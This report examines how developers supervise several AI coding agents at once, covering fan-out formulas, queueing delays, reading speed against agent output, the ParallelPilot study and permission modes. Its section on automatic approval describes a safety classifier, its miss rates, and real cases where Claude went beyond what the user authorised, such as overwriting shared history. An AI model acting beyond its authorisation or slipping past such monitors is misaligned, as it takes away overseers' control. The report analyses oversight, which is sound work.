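# How people steer AI agents that produce more work than anyone can inspect

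## Why people cannot inspect everything agents produce

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code repository. Software developers took up agents early, and some now run several at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of this practice led from Microsoft Research, describes a developer with three copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, open side by side. One builds a feature for the part of a website that visitors see, one fixes a bug in the server behind it, and one writes tests. Each produces a running log of commands, file changes, error messages and occasional questions. The agent fixing the bug stops to ask for clarification while the other two carry on. The agent building the feature finishes, and the developer looks over the result and asks for a dark colour theme as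 well.

With more agents or larger tasks, the developer soon has more logs and changes than they have time to read. They then have to choose which parts to read, and what to change so that the unread parts also come out right. People who use agents to run experiments or draft mathematical proofs face the same choice, but most of the evidence comes from software development, where the problem appeared first.

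### From request to merge

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a date filter to a web page that reports a company's sales. The request starts a session, which is one continuous run of one agent with its own instructions and history. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It divides each session into requests and each request into steps. In each step, the model takes in the session's history, then either calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a command, or gives its final answer. The tool's output goes into the history before the next step begins. The average request took about 9 model calls and 11 tool calls. Half of all requests needed two tool calls or fewer, but one in a hundred needed more than a hundred.

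To add the date filter, the agent would find the code behind the page, write the filter and run the automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. One test might load ten sales, select those from March, and fail if an April sale appears. Once the tests pass, the agent bundles its edits into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can check before they take effect. The tests typically run again at this point on a shared server. A colleague reads the changes, comments on them or approves them, and, once approved, merges them into the code that everyone uses.

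Many teams begin with a ticket instead of a typed message. A ticket describes one piece of work and appears on a task board, where the team can see what is waiting, under way or done. A well-written ticket lists acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished work must meet.

The word "harness" has a narrow and a wide meaning. In *How I think about Codex*, Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, who uses the narrow one. Chua defines the harness as "the collection of instructions and tools" around a model, and treats the model and harness together as the agent. OpenAI supplies this harness with the product and, according to Chua, trains its Codex models with it present. The wide meaning also includes whatever a team puts around its agents: its own instruction files, design documents, tests, and automatic checks that stop a bad change from merging. This report uses the wide meaning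 from here on, because a team can change everything it adds, and each change affects every agent that later works in that setup.

### How fast agents write and people read

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, calculated that average from 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, so the average adult reads about 5.3 tokens a second. Zhu and colleagues timed agents in 4,265 sessions and found that, while generating, Claude produced a median of 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9. Long and colleagues compared these speeds with the reading rate, and by their comparison agents generate text between six and nine times as fast as the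 average adult reads.

That ratio exaggerates the gap for a single agent. Generation takes up about 41% of the time between a request and its answer, and running tools takes up the rest. The token counts also include the model's reasoning, which the session logs hold only in encrypted form. In the Codex sessions, reasoning made up about two-fifths of the output. Across all the response time that Zhu and colleagues recorded, output averaged roughly 19 tokens a second, or three and a half times reading speed. Agents also wait for their users between requests. Counting each pause as at most an hour, waiting took up 64% of session time, which lowers the average over whole sessions to about 7 tokens a second. A developer who did nothing but read could almost keep pace with one such session. With three sessions, the developer could read everything only by leaving finished agents idle for long stretches,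 which would defeat the purpose of running three.

In another respect the ratio understates the difficulty, because Brysbaert's participants read prose. Someone who checks code also has to work out what each change does and what else depends on it. Long and colleagues cite a blog post in which Blake Crosley says that agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute and a focused human reads 20 to 40, though a blog post is weaker evidence than either of the measurements above. They also cite an estimate from Anthropic that one user task leads to about 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of text. Reading that text at the average rate for prose takes more than 13 minutes. The average request in the data of Zhu and colleagues was complete in 4.3 minutes, although those data come from a different group of users.

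No one could read everything that agents produce across a whole company. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. They ran on what Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* describes as the company's most-used internal platform. A Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, adds that automatic screening checks every action before the agent carries it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the screening blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Checking a billion decisions at one second each would take a person almost 32 years without a break. A separate system reviews certain records afterwards and picks out one or two cases in every 1,000, according to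 Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). All these figures are Anthropic's own.

The best-known figure for ordinary companies comes from an anecdote told by Joni Klippert in a New York Times article, which also ran in The Indian Express as *The big bang*. She describes a financial services company that went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 after adopting Cursor, an AI coding tool. A backlog of 1 million lines awaiting review built up, equal to four months of output at the new rate. Klippert has a commercial interest in the problem, as she is chief executive of StackHawk, a security startup that was working with the company. She did not name the client, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Her account illustrates a review backlog but doesn't show how common such backlogs are. The Decoder reports a similar problem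 at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck. The outlet connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the speed of the whole.

Some people have responded by keeping the volume of work within what they can check. Sachin Kamdar, a co-founder of the agent startup Elvex, told the same New York Times reporters that a human must review all of his company's code, because otherwise something will break and nobody will know why. Steve Ruiz, who founded the digital whiteboard company Tldraw, closed its code base to outside contributors in January after a flood of submissions that he believed came from AI bots. Output can then grow no faster than reviewers can check it. An organisation that wants more from its agents has to accept that some of their work will go unread and decide which parts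 to review.

### Where a person's attention goes

People who direct agents spend their attention on saying what they want, correcting work under way and judging results. Different things determine how much attention each task takes, and a method that reduces it for one task often increases it for another.

Telling agents what is wanted takes more effort than typing a sentence. The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed broke large goals into smaller tasks before starting any agents, and told each agent which files mattered, which approach to prefer and what would count as success. One of them gave every new session a specification, the earlier state of the work, a plan and a record of what was already done. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work, and counts planning a change separately from building something new. Preparation takes more effort when there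 are more tasks or the tasks are more unusual, but the effort hardly depends on how much text the agents produce.

To correct an agent while it works, a developer has to answer its questions, approve or refuse its actions, and stop it when it goes wrong. The developer has to be present at the right moment, which is easy to miss. In the interviews, developers most consistently overlooked the events that most needed a quick response, which were requests for clarification and errors. An agent could wait for some time on a question that nobody had seen. Each extra session adds another place to look, which is one reason a person can supervise only a limited number.

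Judging results means deciding whether finished work is correct and whether it is what the person wanted. This is the effort that grows with the volume of output, and better displays do little to reduce it. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that showed developers which agents had finished and which were stuck. The developers found this useful, but a "completed" label didn't show whether the code was correct or the approach sensible. To find out, they still had to check the code or other evidence about it, such as a test they trusted.

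### The same request at three levels

A steering interface is whatever a person reads and changes to direct agents, such as a chat, a task board, or a set of rules and tests. Each gives control at a different level, as the date filter can illustrate.

At the prompt level, a person directs one session at a time. For example, a developer writes "Add a date filter to the sales report page" and watches the agent work. The developer sees in the log that the agent is filtering by the date each sale entered the database, so they interrupt and tell it to use the date of the sale. The agent asks whether the range includes the end date, and the developer says it does. When the agent proposes installing a new calendar component, the developer refuses and points to the one the site already uses. The result will probably match what the developer had in mind, because they settled each question as it came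 up. But the corrections stay in that session's history, and unless somebody writes them down elsewhere, the next agent to build a filter will start without them.

With ticket-level control, the developer specifies the work before the agent starts and checks it after the agent finishes. The developer writes a ticket titled "Date filter for the sales report" with five acceptance criteria: the user can pick a start date and an end date; the page shows sales from the start date through the end date; the filter uses the existing calendar; the total at the foot of the page changes to match; and a test covers a sale on the last day. An agent takes the ticket, works unsupervised and opens a pull request, which the developer compares with the list. The developer can write the next ticket while the agent works. But the agent guesses at anything the ticket leaves out, and the developer may find out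 only when the work is finished. If the ticket didn't mention the total, for instance, the page might show sales for March above a total for the whole year.

Harness-level control changes the conditions under which all agents work. For example, after finding the same faults in three report pages, a developer adds two rules to the instruction file that agents load at the start of every session, often named AGENTS.md. The rules require report pages to use the shared calendar and date ranges to include their last day. The developer also writes a test that opens each report page, picks a range, and blocks the merge if sales from the last day are missing. After that, a one-line request is enough for the sales page and, next month, for the refunds page. This takes more effort than the sales page alone would justify, so it is worthwhile only if more such pages follow. Mistakes in the rules also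 carry over to later pages. If the developer had also written that every report filters by the date of the sale, agents would build the refunds page on the wrong date, and a test based on the same rule would not catch the error.

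## How many agents one person can supervise

A person who runs several agents has to divide their attention between them. Engineers met this problem earlier with robots and drones, and they study it as supervisory control. The operator sets goals, watches for trouble and changes the plan, while the machine does the moment-to-moment steering that a person would do under manual control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, laid much of the groundwork for the field. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood summarise his scheme as five levels of control, ranging from working a robot's motors directly to setting only very general goals.

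The number of machines one person can handle depends largely on how closely they control each one. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering and operations, cites civil aviation rules that let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. It contrasts these with a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS. A developer who approves every command an agent proposes is more like the drone pilot, while one who hands over a task and comes back for the result is more like the commander.

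### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it for robots from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again, including the time to work out what the robot is doing and what it should do next. They preferred the term "interaction effort", because they could not observe whether an operator was thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Their estimate is:

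fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each coding agent works for 20 minutes before it needs attention, and the developer then takes 5 minutes to read the result and give the next instruction. While one agent works, the developer can attend to four others before the first needs attention again, so the developer can supervise five agents in total.

The "+1" is the agent the developer is attending to. Olsen and Wood count it as active only if it keeps working during that time, as a car does while its driver steers. A factory robot doesn't work while someone sets it up, and a coding agent usually doesn't work while the developer reads its result. So in the example, the developer has five agents in rotation, but only four are working at any moment.

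Olsen and Wood tested the relationship in 2004 with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Groups of eight people raced for prize money, each with 18 robots to command. Simple robots stopped at every obstacle, bouncing robots got past some of them, and planning robots found a path around obstacles within sensor range. On average, people kept 1.5 simple robots, 2.9 bouncing robots or 5.1 planning robots active. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average rose to 9.1 planning robots. All the robots had the same controls, so a correct formula would give about the same interaction time for each type, and this one did. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, cut the number of active planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0.

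The longest an agent can run alone is a poor estimate of its neglect time. Olsen and Wood measured how long their robots could operate unattended, and the times were much longer than in actual use. Operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. Similarly, if a developer interrupts a two-hour run every ten minutes to check on it, the agent's neglect time in the formula is ten minutes.

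### Time spent waiting for the operator

The estimate assumes that every agent gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting. It may wait because the operator is busy with another machine, or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Their version is:

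fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 3 minutes for the developer, the 5 minutes of interaction become 8, and the developer can supervise 3.5 agents (20/8 + 1) instead of five.

Cummings and Mitchell measured this waiting by having 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had failed to notice a problem. Under heavy workload, unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of all waiting. Including the waits lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator plan. The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected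 within 30 seconds. Software that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes did worse than expected, because operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

The percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software. Cummings and Mitchell also meant their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. Still, the importance of unnoticed problems matches the interviews by Long and colleagues, which found that developers often missed their agents' questions and errors.

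The formula probably underestimates how many coding agents one developer can supervise, because it adds the time an agent spends queueing to interaction time. The developer is already working with another agent during that wait, so the same minutes are counted twice. Time is lost when a problem goes unnoticed in the drone experiment, because the operator is doing nothing then. Counting the queue as well makes sense for a drone, which may fly into danger while it waits, but a waiting coding agent usually loses only time.

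### Why longer runs help less than expected

Under both formulas, a person could supervise more agents by letting each one run for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code was already working autonomously for longer stretches. If an agent runs for six hours and still needs only 5 minutes of attention, the first formula gives 360/5 + 1, or 73 agents.

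But six hours of work leaves more to read than 20 minutes does. Suppose the developer spends 10 minutes reading for every hour the agent has worked, plus 5 fixed minutes to recall the task and write the next instruction. A six-hour run then takes 65 minutes of attention, and the formula gives 360/65 + 1, or about 6.5 agents. For a run of T hours, it becomes:

fan-out = 60T / (10T + 5) + 1

As T grows, the 5 fixed minutes matter less, and the fraction approaches 60/10, or 6. The total approaches 7 but never passes it.

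| Length of run | 5 fixed minutes only | Plus 10 minutes' reading per hour of work | Plus 5 minutes' reading per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 agents | 3.4 agents | 4 agents |
| 1 hour | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 hours | 73 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| 24 hours | 289 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| Upper limit | none | 7 | 13 |

Going from six-hour to 24-hour runs adds less than half an agent. Halving the reading adds almost five.

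At the average rate that Zhu and colleagues recorded, an hour's output would take about three and a half hours to read in full, so a developer who spends ten minutes on it can read only about a twentieth. By the same formula, a developer who read everything could supervise at most about 1.3 agents.

Reading time doesn't always rise in proportion to running time. An agent that spends most of an hour waiting for slow tests leaves little to read, while a large change can take longer to read than its size suggests because its parts affect one another. These differences change how many agents one person can supervise, but there is still a limit. Once runs are long, a person can supervise more agents of the same kind only by reading a smaller share of what they produce. A summary written by the agent saves time in the same way, because the person reads it instead of the work.

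Longer runs can also take more preparation. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that could act alone for long periods once its operator had described its world and its goal in formal logic. Writing that description could easily take more time than the robot's independence saved. A six-hour coding task may also need a much fuller specification than a 20-minute one. A longer run doesn't always mean more work, either. Olsen and Goodrich noted that an operator can leave a robot alone for longer if it drives more slowly.

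### What happens when requests arrive unevenly

The fan-out formulas use averages, as if agents stopped at regular intervals. In practice, three agents may stop within a minute of each other, then none for 15 minutes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much delay this unevenness causes.

In the simplest model, one person handles one request at a time. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, and handling times vary around their average, with many short ones and a few long ones. The load is the share of time that the person is busy. The average time a request waits before the person starts on it is then:

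average wait = average handling time × load / (1 − load)

If a request takes 5 minutes on average, a person can handle at most 12 an hour. At 9 requests an hour, the load is 75% and the average wait is 15 minutes. At 11 an hour, the load is about 92% and the average wait is 55 minutes. Two extra requests an hour more than triple the wait, even though the person still has 5 free minutes an hour on average. At 12 an hour, the queue grows without limit, because the person can never make up the time lost in quiet spells.

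Half of this waiting comes from the variation in handling times. If every request took exactly 5 minutes, the average waits would fall to 7.5 and 27.5 minutes. The model also assumes that new requests keep arriving however long the queue gets. At 11 requests an hour, about ten are waiting on average. That can't happen to a developer with four agents, because each agent sends no new requests while it waits. The model fits better when an orchestrator, a program that starts and assigns agents, keeps launching new ones, or when one reviewer receives pull requests from a whole team.

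In several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell, operators also performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Nine five-minute requests an hour take up 75% of a person's time, and the original fan-out formula assumes that the person is always busy. A developer who stayed at 70% could supervise 3.5 agents in the first example, the same number as with 3 minutes of waiting.

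Agents can lose less time waiting for a person if they ask questions before they get stuck. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Each agent can search for missing information, ask for it, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work to do is sometimes better off asking early, because it can keep working while the question waits. The best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions together, so priorities that each agent works out separately can't be optimal. In simulations, the paper's coordination method reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system knows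 how likely each search is to succeed. It also assumes that a person can answer each question in one go, which takes far less attention than reviewing a finished feature.

### How many agents people run in practice

Engineers at OpenAI would open a few Codex sessions, assign tasks, review the output and steer the agents. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, report that most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions before switching between them became painful. With more, productivity dropped. Engineers forgot which session was doing what, moved between terminals to get agents back on track, and investigated long tasks that had stalled halfway. OpenAI responded by letting agents take their work from a task board. The range is the team's impression rather than an experimental result, but it is close to what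 the formulas give for agents that need attention about every 20 minutes.

Others put the limit lower. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who now advises companies on the future of work, said in a Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times that he had learnt to run no more than two or three agents at once. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), three sessions that ask frequent questions feel like three colleagues interrupting at once, which may explain why so few can fill a person's attention.

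Some developers run more. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes three to eight agents running side by side in a grid of terminal windows. In another passage, a developer describes saving bigger tasks for moments of distraction, and running restructuring jobs of one to two hours on four projects while writing. Long, well-defined jobs like these have a high neglect time, so the formula would allow more of them at once. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, had more than 50 threads open on some days. He enjoyed it for a couple of months and got a great deal done, but by the end of each week he was worn out from making small decisions and switching context between them. He still tested and approved most results himself.

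Usage data suggest that most people stay well below these numbers. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many Codex agents each user ran at once during one week in June. About 67% of users with company accounts and 64% of individual users never ran two at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's staff, only 11% kept to one at a time, and 29% reached five or more.

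A peak is the number of agents someone started, which may be more than they could follow. A low peak doesn't prove that attention was the limit, because the person may have had only one task worth giving to an agent. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, for example, people used fewer robots as the search neared its end. At OpenAI, users at the 99th percentile ran agents for a combined 71 hours a day. Reading for 10 minutes per agent-hour would have taken them almost 12 hours a day, so they presumably read less than that.

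Automatic checks can take over some of the inspection. *Glite ARF* (2026) describes a framework for running research with coding agents, in which programs verify the work between stages. The checks kept conflicting changes out of the main version of the project while up to twelve sessions ran at once on a single computer. However, the number of sessions doesn't indicate how well the researcher understood their results.

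### Switching costs and the limits of the comparison with drones

Neither fan-out formula has a separate term for switching between agents. Olsen and Goodrich count switching as part of interaction time, as the effort of working out a robot's situation again. They expected this effort to grow with the number of robots, and thought it probably limited fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots were. Using a fixed 5 minutes for interaction time leaves out that growth.

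Suppose each additional agent adds half a minute to the time the developer needs to find their place again. With 20-minute runs, the number of agents the developer can supervise falls from five to about four. With two-hour runs that each need only 5 minutes of attention, it falls from 25 to about 12. The drop is larger because the developer has many more agents to keep track of.

Olsen and Wood found indirect evidence of such a delay. When they slowed down the bouncing robots, people kept 4.4 of them active instead of 1.6, and the implied interaction effort per robot was about 39% higher. Cummings and Mitchell could not isolate the delay because their software recorded when an operator turned to a drone, but not when the operator had understood its situation. For coding agents, the half-minute above is only a guess, although developers interviewed by Long and colleagues also found it hard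 to recover their place after an interruption.

The drone results transfer only partly to agents whose output someone has to understand. An operator can often see on a map that a drone has left its route, and correcting its course need not take longer after an hour of flight. But when a coding agent has worked for an hour, its supervisor has an hour's worth of changes to understand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details a supervisor has to review as dense, lengthy, rapidly generated, and scattered over components that can change or disappear. The drone formulas also assume identical machines with independent tasks, but two agents in the same code base may change the same file or rely on conflicting assumptions.

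Neglect time is harder to measure for coding agents too. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a robot may be closing in on its target quickly while heading into a dead end. That mistake becomes obvious when the robot has to turn back. But a coding agent that has misunderstood its task can produce tidy code that passes its tests, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone reads the code or a customer complains. The time until an agent stops can therefore be much longer than the time it spent doing useful work.

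Interaction time has the opposite weakness, because it can look short when the person has stopped paying attention. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, described actively taking part in an exchange with an AI system without necessarily thinking about what was said. If the developer in the first example started approving results after a one-minute glance, their capacity under the formula would rise from five agents to 21.

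## Prompt-level control: directing agents session by session

The attention a session takes depends on how often the agent has to stop and wait for an answer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capability. For example, the same model can ask before every command or work for an hour without asking.

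### The loop from instruction to result

The agent may first reply to an instruction with a plan. For the date filter, it might propose putting two date fields above the table, filtering by the "created" column (the date each sale entered the database), and writing a test. Once the developer accepts the plan, the agent starts work. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The developer can grant or refuse each request, or interrupt with a correction. When the agent stops, the developer either accepts the result or writes another instruction.

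Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found about four such rounds in a typical session. Each instruction led to an average of 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. At the average reading speed for prose, that output would take 10 minutes to read per instruction, or 40 minutes per session. The higher figures that Long and colleagues cite, 12 actions and 3,200 words, come from sessions where the user was an expert at the task. When the user was a novice, an instruction led to about 5 actions and 600 words.

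In the study, a model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. So even when someone directs a session in person, the agent makes most of the decisions about how to do the work.

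### Four ways to supervise a session

| Setting | When the person has to respond | What the person can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Before each command or file change | A wrong approach made up of reasonable-looking actions |
| Approve the plan | Once, before work starts | Departures from the plan, and details it left out |
| Let the agent act, and interrupt | Whenever they see a problem | Anything that happens while they look elsewhere |
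| Let a classifier approve routine actions | After it has blocked several actions | Dangerous actions it allows, and safe actions that do the wrong thing |

Approving every action lets the developer stop a harmful command before it runs, but it also breaks the work into pieces too small to judge. A request to edit the sales report looks much the same whether the filter uses the right date or the wrong one, unless the developer reads the edit closely. If all 40 actions in an average session needed permission and each answer took 10 seconds, the developer would spend almost 7 minutes answering. They would also have to stay nearby, because the agent can't continue without their approval.

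Approving a plan takes one decision instead of 40, and it happens when changing direction is easiest. A developer who reads "filter by the created column" can correct it before the agent has written anything. But the plan may not mention the column, or the agent may change course when a test fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Developers who do this have in effect approved work they haven't seen.

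Letting the agent act and interrupting when necessary removes the waiting. This works well for a developer who is watching one session and can recognize a mistake. With several sessions, mistakes are easier to miss.

### How often people approve and interrupt

In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median stretch, or turn, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

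Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Interrupting is the only way to stop an agent that never asks permission, and longer turns leave more time to do it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. And a 9% interruption rate leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted, with no way to tell from the data whether users watched those turns and were satisfied or weren't watching at all.

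Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5%, users changed their requirements.

Claude also stops on its own. In a sample of completed turns, 35% of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% tried to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% asked for approval. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions mean the user doesn't have to spot every ambiguity. They don't help when the agent misunderstands a request but shows no sign of uncertainty. For example, an agent that takes "date" to mean the created column has no reason to ask.

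### How automatic approval works

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic says the constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, where users who have seen many similar requests approve new ones without examining them. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because careful users would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A better measure would be how many of the accepted requests users should have refused, which Anthropic doesn't report.

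Auto mode hands most of these decisions to software. Claude Code allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without checks, since the developer can review the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to allow something dangerous. Each action first goes through a fast filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again, reasoning step by step.

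When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the decision goes to the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

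In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a pull request, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of changes on a shared server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

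Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement on switching off permission requests, but arguably a step back for someone who examines every request carefully. How it compares with a tired person who clicks "approve" is still unknown. The 52 cases don't show this because they include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and omit any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

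The classifier also has a narrower job than a human supervisor, since it looks only for actions that could do damage or that the user didn't authorise. An edit that filters sales by the wrong date is an ordinary change inside the project folder, so it would never reach the classifier. Automatic approval can spare a developer most permission requests, but somebody still has to check whether the agent understood the task.

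### ParallelPilot and the limits of a better overview

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers about running several of these loops at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, the most common number. The developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with parallel sessions, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. They usually started another session because they were waiting for the first. One developer, who ran five or six at a time, said he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it.

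The developers worked out their own ways to cope. They planned which tasks could run side by side, and 11 of the 14 divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. Half kept written logs of decisions and results. Ten arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, though the windows were sometimes too small to show detail.

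ParallelPilot builds these habits into a tool that runs alongside the developer's usual coding agent. Its planning screen reads the tickets and the code, marks tasks that would change the same file or need another task's output, and proposes an order that the developer can edit. A session log keeps the full record, a medium-length summary and a one-line status for each agent. The dashboard shows a card for each task, and the card blinks when an agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long.

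The team tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers at the company, 15 of whom rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small software projects with six tickets apiece, using ParallelPilot for one and GitHub Copilot without it for the other. The team varied which tool developers used first and which project they used it for.

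| Average, unless stated otherwise | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Participants who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
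| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The differences in the last three rows were not statistically significant. An experiment with 16 people could miss a modest improvement, but the same people reported a large improvement in noticing when an agent needed them. The tool helped them notice which agents needed attention much more reliably than it helped them deal with what they found. When the researchers asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

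Some participants felt they understood the work less well with the dashboard. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they changed windows, and two said this helped them remember it. One described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect results closely, because the plan encouraged them to keep moving.

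The throughput figures measure how fast participants got tickets implemented, but not how many implementations were correct. Participants did not have to review code or merge changes, and the researchers checked only that a completed ticket matched an actual change in the code. At the rates in the table, an hour of work would produce about 16 tickets without the tool and 27 with it. If each ticket took 3 minutes to review, reviewing that hour's work would take about 49 minutes without the tool and 80 minutes with it.

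It is also unclear which part of the package helped. Participants watched a five-minute video about the tool and the five practices behind it. Of the eight who used ParallelPilot first, six said they later applied what they had learned when working without it. Some of the benefit may come from advice that any developer could follow without the software, such as checking for shared files and deciding the order of dependent tasks before starting.

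### Approval fatigue and loss of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with this kind of supervision in *Ironies of automation* (1983). As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared when they most need to step in. Automation takes away the routine work that keeps a person in practice and up to date, and leaves them with rare, difficult cases.

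With automatic approval, a classifier handles routine requests, so the developer is less likely to tire of them. But when the classifier blocks three actions in a row and the session stops, the developer has to judge a situation whose earlier steps they may not have followed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the argument to AI agents and claims that supervising them weakens the abilities needed to do it. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own. It reviews studies of automation in which people accepted wrong suggestions and became less vigilant, and studies of AI use that found poorer critical thinking and loss of skill. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The evidence closest to coding agents is mostly developers' own accounts and observations of how developers work, including a tendency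 to assume that code is correct once it passes its tests.

This evidence supports the claims about attention and familiarity better than the claim about loss of skill. Attention can lapse within an afternoon, and familiarity with a piece of code can fade within a session, as ParallelPilot's participants reported. Loss of skill would take months to show, and researchers would have to test the same developers repeatedly, with and without agents, to see whether they got worse at finding errors. The studies that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi review make such a loss plausible for people who supervise coding agents, but they don't show how large it would be.

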